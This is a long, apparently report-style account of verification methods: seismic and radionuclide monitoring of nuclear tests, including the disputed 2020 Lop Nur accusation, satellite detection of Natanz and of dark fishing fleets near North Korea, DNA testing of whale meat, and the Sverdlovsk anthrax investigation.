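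*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports a wide gap between the P-to-S ratios of North Korea's explosions and those of six aftershocks. At one South Korean array, each explosion's ratio was at least 20 standard deviations from the aftershocks' range. According to the paper, this result does not carry over directly to ordinary earthquakes in the same area. After North Korea's 2017 test, part of the ground above the explosion collapsed. The P-to-S ratio distinguished this collapse from an explosion but not clearly from an earthquake.

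Radioactive xenon can show that a nuclear reaction happened and roughly when. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it, so detecting it proves little by itself, but the ratio between its isotopes changes as they decay. Half of any xenon-133 decays in 5.2 days, and half of any xenon-131m in about 12. After 55 days, about one part in 1,400 of the xenon-133 remains but one part in 25 of the xenon-131m, so the ratio between them has shifted almost sixtyfold. Analysts have to allow for the fresh xenon that decaying iodine adds. Reactors also produce a different mixture from a nuclear test, because they run for months and the longer-lived isotope has time to build up.

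### From magnitude to yield

The yield of a bomb is the energy it releases. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula that John Murphy published in 1996, based on Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and a ten-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 5.2. Because ten times the yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, even a small error in magnitude matters. An error of 0.3, which is easily possible for a weak event, throws off the yield estimate by a factor of 2.5.

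The type of rock matters even more. Murphy's corresponding formula for Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the energy, is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield). A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.1 by the Kazakhstan formula. Anyone who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that Moscow had broken the 1974 treaty. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit in the 1980s, and many seismologists attributed the accusations to this sort of mistake.

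A tester can also weaken the signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The gas pushes on the cavity walls instead of crushing the rock next to the bomb. According to a 2012 US National Academy of Sciences report cited by Liang, the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report's estimate for hard rock was only 20 to 40. Kitov reports a factor of about 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities.

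Kitov estimates that decoupling a one-kiloton test would require a cavity about 20 meters in radius, which means secretly removing more than 33,000 cubic meters of rock. The explosion would also vaporize rock, and Kitov expects the products to seep out through cracks if the cavity is in hard rock, so radionuclide stations could detect them. Thick salt would contain the products better than hard rock would.

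### What North Korea's tests revealed about the network

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and announced each one, so seismologists could check their methods against known explosions. The first had a magnitude of only 4.1, and most estimates put its yield below a kiloton, but more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. The last, in September 2017, reached 6.1. No expert seriously doubted that each of the six was an explosion.

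Xenon was much less dependable. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected traces of the gas consistent with a release from North Korea. But the network found none after the larger 2009 test, apparently because the gas had stayed trapped inside the mountain.

In 2013, the network again found nothing for weeks after the test on February 12. Then, 55 days after the explosion, on April 8 and 9, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometers from the test site, measured xenon-131m and xenon-133. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia measured smaller amounts. The ratio of the two isotopes fitted a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and weather models showed that the air could have come from the test site. The CTBTO could not completely exclude a reactor as the source, but knew of no reactor release that would explain the measurements. The gas may have escaped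 when the North Koreans opened a tunnel.

Knowing the date of the tremor helped analysts interpret this detection. If nobody had noticed the tremor, they would have had only two faint readings, an approximate age and a large region of possible sources. A lack of xenon is also weak evidence that no test took place, since the network detected none from North Korea's 2009 explosion.

### The flash of 1979

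On September 22, 1979, a US Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly blocks the light from the fireball. Vela satellites had recorded double flashes dozens of times before, always from real tests.

President Jimmy Carter's administration asked a panel of scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the evidence. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors did not match the way they had in earlier tests. In 1980, the panel concluded that the signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

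Others in the government disagreed. The US Naval Research Laboratory detected underwater sounds that pointed to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south of Africa. Aircraft that searched for fallout found none, but Australian sheep slaughtered that autumn had traces of radioactive iodine in their thyroids. In 2018, the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reexamined the iodine and the sounds and concluded that the flash was a nuclear test.

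Many analysts suspect that Israel carried out a test, perhaps with South African help. Both countries belonged to the 1963 treaty, so a test in the atmosphere would have been a clear violation, but neither has admitted to one, and Washington never formally accused anyone. The case for a test is fairly strong, mainly because the evidence from the sheep and the underwater sounds is independent of the satellite data, so a meteoroid could not have caused all three. If the flights sent to look for fallout had found any, there would have been little doubt left.

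### The Arctic tremor of 1997

On August 16, 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the CTBT less than a year earlier. US intelligence had noticed activity at the site that week, and early estimates placed the tremor close by, so some American officials suspected a secret test. Newspapers reported the suspicion within days.

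Using recordings from more stations, seismologists relocated the source to the floor of the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. Norwegian seismologists found a smaller tremor from the same place a few hours later, which looked like an aftershock. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim at Columbia University found that the first tremor had much stronger S waves than a 1990 nuclear test recorded at the same Finnish station. That autumn, a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the event was almost certainly not a nuclear test.

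PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* reports that independent experts raised this error again in 2026. The officials' two pieces of evidence seemed to support each other, but the activity at the test site could not show where the tremor came from. Russia could well have been preparing a legal experiment that week when an unrelated earthquake happened under the sea.

### The accusation over Lop Nur

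On February 6, 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test more than five years earlier, on June 22, 2020, and had used decoupling to hide it. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons (Michigan Public, 2026).

On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Lop Nur test site in western China, about 720 kilometers away. "There is very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion," he said (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw declined to answer when asked whether Washington had other intelligence. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

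The CTBTO said on February 6 that its network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. On February 17, it said the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC, but that both were far below 500 tonnes and the data could not establish their cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain. The CTBTO probably found the two events in a closer search of its data, since Kitov notes that the network's bulletin for that day lists only one event in the region, the magnitude 4 earthquake more than an hour later.

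NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal from the region at the same time. The signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as they are in an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern at a single station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

### How big would the explosion have been?

The Kazakhstan formula is a reasonable choice for Lop Nur. *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* (1994) describes hard rock that resembles the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan more than Nevada. Turning the formula around for a magnitude of 2.75 gives

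log₁₀(yield) = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = −2.27

so the yield is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tonnes of TNT. If the magnitude is off by 0.3 either way, the range is about 2 to 14 tonnes.

Even this range is too narrow, because Murphy's formula is based on data from much larger explosions. Seismologists often assume that below a kiloton, magnitude falls by 1 unit instead of 0.75 for each tenfold drop in yield. That assumption gives a yield of 20 tonnes. Published estimates are similar. NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tonnes, and the US State Department about 10. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the event might correspond to tens of tonnes.

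All these figures assume that the explosive was in solid rock. If China used a cavity that weakened the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the estimate of 5.4 tonnes rises to between 110 and 220 tonnes, and the estimate of 20 tonnes rises to between 400 and 800. Tests of that size would be more useful militarily. Liang, again citing the National Academy report, says that tests below 100 tons help mainly with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve warhead designs.

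Rombach starts from the State Department's figure of 10 tons, raises it to 200 to 400 tons by assuming the explosion was decoupled (muffled by an underground cavity), and argues that an explosion that large was probably nuclear because legal experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular because the yield is large only if there was a cavity, and the main reason to think there was a cavity is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, about 10 tons of ordinary explosives would be enough to produce the seismic signal, and mining companies set off blasts of that size all the time.

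### Why the experts disagree

One difficulty is locating the event with a single array. Analysts estimate direction from the order in which the wave reached the sensors, and distance from the time between the arrivals of the P and S waves. At 720 kilometers, an error of one degree in direction moves the source by nearly 13 kilometers, and errors of several degrees are common for weak signals. Both locations the CTBTO published are more than 100 kilometers from the test site, by Osugi's estimate, and NORSAR says nobody can determine the position precisely. Yeaw's claim that the event came from the test site therefore needs other evidence, which the US government has not released.

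The second tremor is also hard to interpret. Rombach suggests that the first tremor was an explosion and the second, 12 seconds later, was the roof of its cavity falling in. The CTBTO's positions for the two tremors are nearly 60 kilometers apart, which would rule out a shared cavity if they were accurate, but they may well not be. Yeaw described "a singular explosion," according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

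The P-to-S ratio is also less reliable when it comes from a single station. An earthquake sends strong S waves in some directions and weak ones in others, depending on how the fault is tilted, so a station in a weak direction will record something like an explosion. This would be obvious with ten stations all around the source, but the 2020 event was so small that its waves were weaker than the background noise almost everywhere else.

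A larger tremor near the test site, of magnitude 4.8, was much easier to explain. Many stations recorded it in February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) compared its waves with older recordings and found that they resembled those from the region's earthquakes more than those from China's past tests. China's ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so none of them shows what a test of magnitude 2.75 would look like.

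Small tremors are also far more common. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each drop of one magnitude, so there should be nearly 18 times as many above magnitude 2.75 as above 4. Kitov searched the network's data for June 21 to 23, 2020, for signals whose shapes matched recordings of known events, a method that can detect signals about ten times weaker than the usual one can. The search found 30 events in the region around Lop Nur, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, and only one in the six hours before, so Kitov suspected that most were mining and other industrial blasts. Kitov did not know the hour of the alleged test, but 9:18 falls in the busy period. Mining blasts are also explosions, so a high P-to-S ratio would not rule one out.

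The seismic signal contains so little information that experts rely on what they already believed about China. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Brumfiel that the accusation should be taken seriously, partly because of recent construction at Lop Nur, including at least one new tunnel, and partly because secret intelligence might support it. Others recall 1997, when US officials suspected Russia of a nuclear test that seismologists concluded was an earthquake. CSIS compared satellite images of a tunnel at Lop Nur and found nothing that supported or disproved the claim.

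The case was still publicly unresolved in December 2026. The available recordings are consistent with a small nuclear test, a conventional blast or an earthquake, and do not justify Yeaw's near certainty. On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). Such experiments may help identify the next ambiguous tremor. In 2023, Jill Hruby, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor each other's legal experiments, according to Arms Control Association's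 *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right*.

If the CTBT had been in force in 2020, Washington could have demanded an inspection. The treaty limits an inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometers, no more than 50 kilometers across. That is too small to include both of the positions the CTBTO gave, so Washington would have had to choose the place carefully. Any xenon from 2020 would have decayed within months, so inspectors who went now would have to find the cavity, if there is one, and drill into it.

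## Finding hidden sites and illegal goods from commercial data

An investigator with doubts about a building or a product can buy another satellite image or sample, whereas nobody can record the Lop Nur tremor again. Private groups bought images and samples to expose a uranium plant in Iran, a fishing fleet in North Korean waters and the sale of protected whales in Japan. In each case, they could show fairly quickly that the plant, fleet or trade existed, but it was harder to show that it broke a rule.

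### A tip about Natanz

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. Alireza Jafarzadeh, a representative of the group, said the government had disguised the Natanz site as a project to stop the spread of deserts and was managing it through a front company, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

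The Institute for Science and International Security (2002), a research group in Washington, used the exiles' information to locate both places and bought images of them from the satellite company DigitalGlobe. CNN reported the findings on December 12. The tip had made the search affordable, because covering all of Iran, about 1.6 million square kilometers, would have taken roughly 6,000 standard images from DigitalGlobe's satellite at the time.

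Arak was the easier site to identify. The institute concluded from the photographs that it was a plant for making heavy water, which one type of nuclear reactor needs. Such plants have tall towers that analysts can compare with those of known plants. The power reactor under construction at Bushehr did not use heavy water, and Iran's research reactors used too little to justify a plant. The institute therefore inferred that Iran was probably planning another reactor, but could not find one. In May 2003, Iran confirmed that it intended to build a heavy-water reactor at Arak.

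The exiles correctly identified the location of the Natanz site but were apparently wrong that it would make fuel for reactors. The institute thought this unlikely and suggested that the site was a plant for enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of the type that sustains a chain reaction. In the photographs, the buildings looked most suitable for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that do this work. The Arms Control Association noted that the institute had also relied on "other sources" for Natanz, whereas it cited only the images for Arak.

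The images also showed that Iran was putting part of Natanz underground. US State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said Iran "clearly intended to harden and bury that facility," according to the Acronym Institute. Overhead images could not show how many centrifuges Iran would install or how far it would enrich the uranium. The enrichment level mattered most, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Albright and Hinderstein (2003) acknowledged in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* that the plant could serve civil purposes.

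The images also did not show a violation. Iran belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. But Iran's agreement with the agency did not require it to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA had been asking governments since the 1990s to report new plants before construction began, and Iran had refused. Natanz did not appear to be operating when the images were published in December 2002, so Iran could still claim to be barely within the rules. It later told the IAEA that it would start testing single centrifuges in June 2003. If those tests used uranium, the six-month deadline fell in December 2002.

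### Who found the site?

The source of the exile group's information about Natanz is still disputed. The group credited its own contacts inside Iran, but several journalists later reported that Israeli intelligence had found the site and passed the information to the exiles, who could publish it without exposing the source. The United States may also have known about the site beforehand. When reporters asked about the exiles' claims on August 14, 2002, a State Department spokesman declined to comment because the claims involved intelligence matters. That reply is consistent with earlier American knowledge but does not prove it.

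If the exiles' word had been the only evidence, the source of their tip would have mattered a great deal, since an intelligence service can pass on a false tip as easily as a true one. The satellite images made the source less important, because anyone could buy the same images and see that Iran was building something large at Natanz.

The images gave less support to the claim about centrifuges, which also depended on the institute's unnamed sources. If those sources and the exiles had both learned of Natanz from the same intelligence service, they should be counted as one source. But they disagreed about the site's purpose, which suggests that they were not just repeating each other.

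### From the pictures to the Security Council

Inspectors settled the question in February 2003, after Iran postponed a visit that the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, had planned for December 2002. According to the Wisconsin Project, Iran had by then installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant at Natanz and was building a commercial plant for over 50,000 centrifuges. The IAEA described the centrifuges as sophisticated and the result of a large, expensive effort.

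Over the following months, the IAEA found the clearest breaches elsewhere. It established that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at a workshop in Tehran. The workshop belonged to the Kalaye Electric Company, apparently the front company that Jafarzadeh had named. In September 2005, the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported the case to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the tip.

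### Counting boats that do not want to be seen

In 2017, after North Korea tested ballistic missiles, the Security Council also banned other countries from buying North Korean seafood and banned North Korea from selling or transferring fishing rights. From that September, no foreign fleet could legally pay to fish in North Korean waters.

The South Korean Coast Guard nevertheless saw hundreds of vessels crossing into North Korean waters, and random inspections by South Korean fisheries officers suggested that the vessels came from China. To find out how many there were and what they were doing, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined four kinds of satellite data in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*. Several of the researchers worked for Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks fishing vessels.

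Many ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which satellites can pick up. Most of the boats in North Korean waters did not broadcast, so the team had to find them by other means. Their silence was not suspicious in itself. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing worldwide was missing from public tracking systems in 2017–2021. Many of these "dark" boats fish legally and report their positions privately to their own governments.

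| Data | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AIS signals | Identity, route and home port | Few of the boats broadcast |
| Radar images | Large metal vessels, even through cloud | Irregular coverage, and small wooden boats do not appear |
| Night-light images | Boats with bright lamps, every night | Cloud, and unlit boats do not appear |
| High-resolution photographs | Type of vessel and how it was fishing | Cloud, and limited coverage |

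Most of the foreign boats were pair trawlers, which are recognizable from above because they work in twos and drag a net between them. Park and colleagues obtained 22 days of photographs covering most of the waters that North Korea claims, at about three meters per pixel. They trained a neural network to pick out the pairs, then had a sharper satellite camera photograph the same fleet to confirm that the boats were trawlers. As a further check, they searched radar images for vessels within 535 meters of each other. They counted at least 796 pair trawlers in 2017 and 588 in 2018.

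The other foreign boats were lighting vessels, 55 to 60 meters long, which attract squid at night with as many as 700 bulbs. They are so much brighter than other boats in the region that the team could identify them in night-light images. There were at least 108 in 2017, which brings the foreign fleet that year to 904 vessels, and at least 130 in 2018, which brings it to 718.

On October 24, 2017, a radar satellite and the night-light sensor passed over the area two hours apart, and each detected a fleet that the other missed. The radar image showed the pair trawlers, which were absent from the night-light image because they carried no bright lamps. The night-light image showed North Korea's own squid boats, which are wooden and have 5 to 20 bulbs.

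### How reliable were the numbers?

The vessel counts are probably too low, because clouds hid some boats and the images did not always cover the whole area. To reduce the error, the researchers used the highest count from each half month. Their results agreed well with the South Korean Coast Guard's count of boats crossing into and out of North Korean waters, considering how different the two methods' weaknesses are. The researchers estimated from satellite data that the foreign boats did 91,400 days of fishing in 2017 and 67,300 in 2018, or 70 and 91 percent of what the coast guard's figures implied.

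The evidence that the boats were Chinese is also strong, though less direct. The team matched 140 of the trawlers in the photographs to AIS signals and traced them to Chinese ports. Boats that broadcast might differ from those that stay silent, but the South Korean inspections also pointed to China.

The catch estimate is much weaker because the researchers did not measure the catch directly. They multiplied the number of fishing days by the catch rates of smaller boats in nearby waters. This gave 101,300 tonnes in 2017 and 62,800 tonnes in 2018, or about one tonne per boat per day. The two years' catch would have been worth about $446 million and roughly equal to the combined catch of Japan and South Korea. The researchers considered the assumed rate conservative because the Chinese boats were larger, but any error in the rate changes the total by the same proportion. The 2017 figure also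 covers the whole year, so some of that squid may have been caught before the sanctions applied.

The satellites could not show whether any government had approved the fishing. If China or North Korea had given permission, that government was violating the sanctions. If neither had, the boats were breaking Chinese rules on fishing abroad and violating North Korea's rights over its own waters. The team could therefore conclude that the fishing was illegal without knowing who was responsible. China said it supported the sanctions and denied allowing the fishing. Some of the boats may have been what the researchers call "three-no boats," with no registration, flag or license.

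The search also found a violation in Russian waters, where about 3,000 small North Korean boats fished in 2018, although Russia had authorized fewer than 100 since 2014. The boats spent 222,000 days fishing there in 2018, up from 39,000 in 2015. The researchers suspect that the Chinese trawlers had driven them out of North Korean waters. The boats were not fit for such a long trip, and 505 of them washed ashore in Japan between 2014 and 2018, often after the crew had starved.

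Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* called on governments to act when the study appeared in July 2020. Dark fishing in the region then fell sharply. In *No longer a secret*, lead researcher Park says that activity in 2019 was similar to earlier years but dropped in 2020, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic and closer satellite monitoring. It is hard to credit the study with much of the drop, because North Korea had closed its borders that January. Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis* found a decline in Russian waters too, which could mean that North Korean crews were staying home or faced less competition from Chinese trawlers.

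### A DNA laboratory in a hotel room

Illegal goods can be easier to find than the people who produce them, because somebody has to offer them for sale. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governs whaling under a 1946 treaty, has banned commercial whaling since 1986. The treaty lets each member issue its own permits to kill whales for research, and Japan used such permits to catch the relatively abundant minke whale and sold the meat. Shops often labeled the meat only "kujira," or whale, so customers could not tell legal minke from protected humpback.

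Earthtrust, a conservation group in Hawaii, suspected that traders were using the legal market to sell protected species. It asked two biologists at the University of Hawaii, Scott Baker and Stephen Palumbi, whether they could identify a whale from a piece of its meat. BioWorld reports that in spring 1993, Baker took a DNA-copying machine to Tokyo in his luggage and set it up in a hotel room. Three local shoppers spent three months buying whale meat around Japan's main island, sometimes from under the counter.

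Baker needed a laboratory in Japan because wildlife trade rules prohibited taking whale tissue or its DNA out of the country. The rules did not cover artificial copies, so he copied a short stretch of DNA from each sample, attached the copies to tiny magnetic beads and washed away the whale's own DNA. Then he took the beads back to Hawaii, where the two scientists read the sequences. Their 1994 paper in *Science* covered 16 products. The method seems to have failed on many others. *Molecular Genetic Identification of Whales, Dolphins, and Porpoises* reports 18 identifications from the 41 samples collected that year (Dizon, Baker and colleagues, 2000).

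### How the matching works

The scientists used part of the control region of mitochondrial DNA, which changes quickly enough over generations to differ between most whale species. They aligned each sample's sequence with those from known species and counted the positions that differed. A computer then arranged the sequences in a family tree, placing the most similar ones on neighboring branches.

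Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sample differs from known humpbacks at 3 positions and from known fin whales at 40. If humpbacks differ from each other at up to 6 positions, the sample is well within their range of variation. A sample that differed from every known humpback at 15 positions would be harder to identify, because it could come from an unusual humpback or from a species missing from the reference collection. Baker and his colleagues later recommended treating an identification as confirmed only when the sample fell within a species' known range of variation.

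The computer tests how stable a grouping is by rebuilding the tree many times, each time from a random selection of the DNA positions. For most baleen whales, the group that includes humpbacks, fin whales and minkes, the species groupings appeared in 95 to 100 percent of the rebuilt trees.

*Molecular genetic identification of whale and dolphin products from commercial markets* (1996) reports that the 16 products contained minke, fin and humpback whales, and one or two species of dolphin.

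### Could the meat have been legal?

Finding a protected species in a shop did not prove that anyone had hunted it illegally. Dizon and colleagues list several legal sources that an investigator had to consider:

- minke whales caught under Japan's research permits
- beaked whales and other small toothed whales, which Japan allowed its coastal hunters to catch
- whales that had died in fishing nets, occasionally including humpbacks
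- frozen meat from before the ban, or from whales that Iceland caught for research between 1986 and 1989
- minke, Bryde's and sperm whales that Japan caught until 1987 under a formal objection to the ban

The DNA test could not show when a whale had died. The IWC had protected humpbacks since 1966, so humpback meat from a legal hunt would have been frozen for about 27 years by the time of the 1993 survey. *Evolutionary Trees from the Tabloids and Beyond* (Thanukos, 2010) gives a range of 4 to 27 years of storage for the protected species in the survey. It is implausible that meat on a shop counter had been frozen for decades, but it could have come from a whale that had recently died in a fishing net. The survey therefore gave good reason to suspect illegal hunting but did not prove it.

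One suspicious product turned out to have an innocent explanation. According to Levinton's *The Return of the Molecular Sleuth*, scientists matched a piece of meat to a single whale, a cross between a blue whale and a fin whale, which whalers had harpooned off Iceland in 1989. Japan had bought frozen meat from Iceland's research catch, which included such hybrids. Scientists could trace the meat only because they had a DNA record of that animal.

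### Comparing sales with reported deaths

Scientists made a stronger case by estimating how many whales were reaching the market and comparing that number with official figures. South Korea had no legal whaling, so every whale on sale should have died accidentally in a net. But a minke could sell for as much as $100,000 wholesale, which gave fishermen a reason to hunt minkes and claim the deaths were accidental.

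Scientists can use DNA profiles, which distinguish individual whales, to estimate the total number of whales on the market. Suppose shoppers buy meat from 50 different whales in spring and 50 in autumn, and 10 whales appear in both sets. A fifth of the autumn whales had also appeared in spring, which suggests that the 50 spring whales were about a fifth of the total, so the total would be about 250. The real calculation also has to allow for meat that sells out between visits.

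Baker told the US Congress that this approach gave an estimate of more than 820 minke whales killed in South Korea over five years, compared with 440 reported (Baker (2009), in *Written Testimony of C. Scott Baker*). The difference could not show how many of the unreported whales fishermen had hunted and how many they had caught by accident. But in January 2008, South Korean police announced an investigation into organized illegal whaling. They had seized 50 tonnes of minke meat and questioned more than 70 people, including the operators of 46 restaurants.

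In Japan, the evidence was the amount of meat from a protected population of minke whales. The IWC has protected this depleted population, which lives in the Sea of Japan, since 1986, while the research whalers had worked mainly in the open Pacific. Baker and his colleagues estimated that more than 46 percent of over 250 North Pacific minke products came from the protected population. Reported accidental deaths before 2001 were far too few to account for so much meat. The scientists concluded that deaths in fishing nets and illegal hunting had together killed more than 100 of these whales a year since the early to mid-1990s.

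### How governments and whalers responded

The whaling industry denounced the first results, but Japan's government soon cracked down, according to Hakai Magazine's *Seafood CSI*. Dizon and colleagues found no significant difference in the mix of species between conservation groups' surveys and one by Japan's own Fisheries Agency. This suggests that the groups hadn't skewed their results by seeking out the most incriminating meat, although some shoppers did favor unusual products. Laboratory error was a more practical concern. Two laboratories that tested the same 1995 samples disagreed on a few, possibly because of contamination or gaps in the reference collections.

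At the IWC's May 1994 meeting, where Baker presented the findings, members called on Japan to replace its lethal research in the North Pacific with skin samples from living whales. Japan sent its whalers out anyway. In 1997, the IWC encouraged governments to report their frozen stockpiles and keep DNA samples from every whale that entered the market. With a complete register of these samples, an investigator could check any piece of meat against the legal catch, and meat that matched no sample would be strong evidence of a violation.

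Japan and Norway did set up registers, but neither gave access to outsiders, even the IWC's own staff, as National Geographic's *Scientists, film-makers team up to expose illegal international trade in whale meat* reported. Scientists could still compare meat from different shops. Baker, Brownell and Funahashi (2010), in *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, matched meat from a restaurant in Seoul to products bought in Japan. International trade in those species was illegal, so the match was evidence of smuggling, and the researchers gave it to the authorities.

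### Cueing and confirmation

Intelligence analysts use the word "cue" for a tip or observation that shows them where to look. The exiles provided a cue for Natanz, the coast guard provided one for the fishing fleet, and Earthtrust provided a vaguer one for the whale meat. A cue saves money and reduces false alarms. Suppose an analyst mistakes one ordinary building in 100 for a secret plant, and a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings. Checking them all would produce about 100 false alarms. If a tip narrows the search to 20 buildings, the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to searching satellite images for hidden data centers.

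The confirmation has to come from a source that would not repeat the cue's mistakes. If two methods each give a false alarm one time in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm about the same building only one time in 10,000. If their errors share a cause, the second method adds little evidence. The coast guard and the satellites counted the fishing boats in such different ways that a shared error is unlikely. At Natanz, the photographs independently confirmed that the site existed, but only the inspectors could confirm what was in it.

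One drawback of cues is that investigators tend to find what somebody already suspected. The North Korean boats in Russian waters were partly an exception, because the satellites recorded every bright light in the area, not only those on Chinese boats. Market surveys can also turn up surprises, since the shopper does not need to know where the goods came from. But someone who buys a restricted AI chip and takes it apart will face the same problem as the whale scientists, because identifying a product does not show whether the seller obtained it legally.

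## Testing an accusation before believing it

Around 1980, the United States accused the Soviet Union, in two unrelated cases, of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ and toxin weapons. American officials said that anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and a scientific study confirmed this in 1994. They also said that Soviet allies were attacking villages in Southeast Asia with a poison called yellow rain. Most of the evidence for that second accusation was discredited, although the accusation still has defenders.

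### The Sverdlovsk epidemic

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals, in Sverdlovsk, a city about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. A Russian-language magazine in West Germany reported the epidemic in January 1980. Its anonymous source blamed an explosion at a military site and put the deaths at roughly a thousand. American analysts then reexamined satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military installation in the city, and signs of a visit by the Soviet defense minister.

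In March 1980, the Soviet government told the US embassy that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which private sellers had sold in violation of veterinary rules. This explanation was plausible. The region had recorded 35 anthrax outbreaks between 1956 and 1968, and contaminated sausage had probably killed 27 people in another Soviet city in 1927. The explanation could also account for roadblocks, because the authorities stopped vehicles on the way into Sverdlovsk to confiscate and burn uninspected meat.

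The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the US government on the outbreak in 1980, spent years asking Soviet officials for more information. In April 1988, three Soviet physicians who had dealt with the epidemic came to the United States and presented their data to more than 200 scientists and officials. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths, and showed autopsy photographs of bleeding in the intestines. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called the account "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks," but he also wanted further study. An editorial on the same page called the evidence for both American accusations "largely discredited."

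Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president in 1992, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt. The admission made the American accusation much more credible, but it could not show how people had caught the disease. In June, Meselson and several colleagues began their own investigation in the city.

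### Where the victims spent their days

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the epidemic without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews about 43 of the dead and nine survivors. They identified 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

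Contaminated meat and airborne spores should produce different maps of cases. The meat would make people ill wherever they bought or ate it, while a cloud of spores would infect people in a strip running downwind from the source. The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors. It mapped most workers at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 patients were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip.

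Five of the patients were military reservists who lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended daytime classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on April 2. The first recorded patient fell ill on April 4, so the reservists were probably exposed within a couple of days of their first class. Airport records show that the wind blew along the strip from early morning until evening on April 2, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month.

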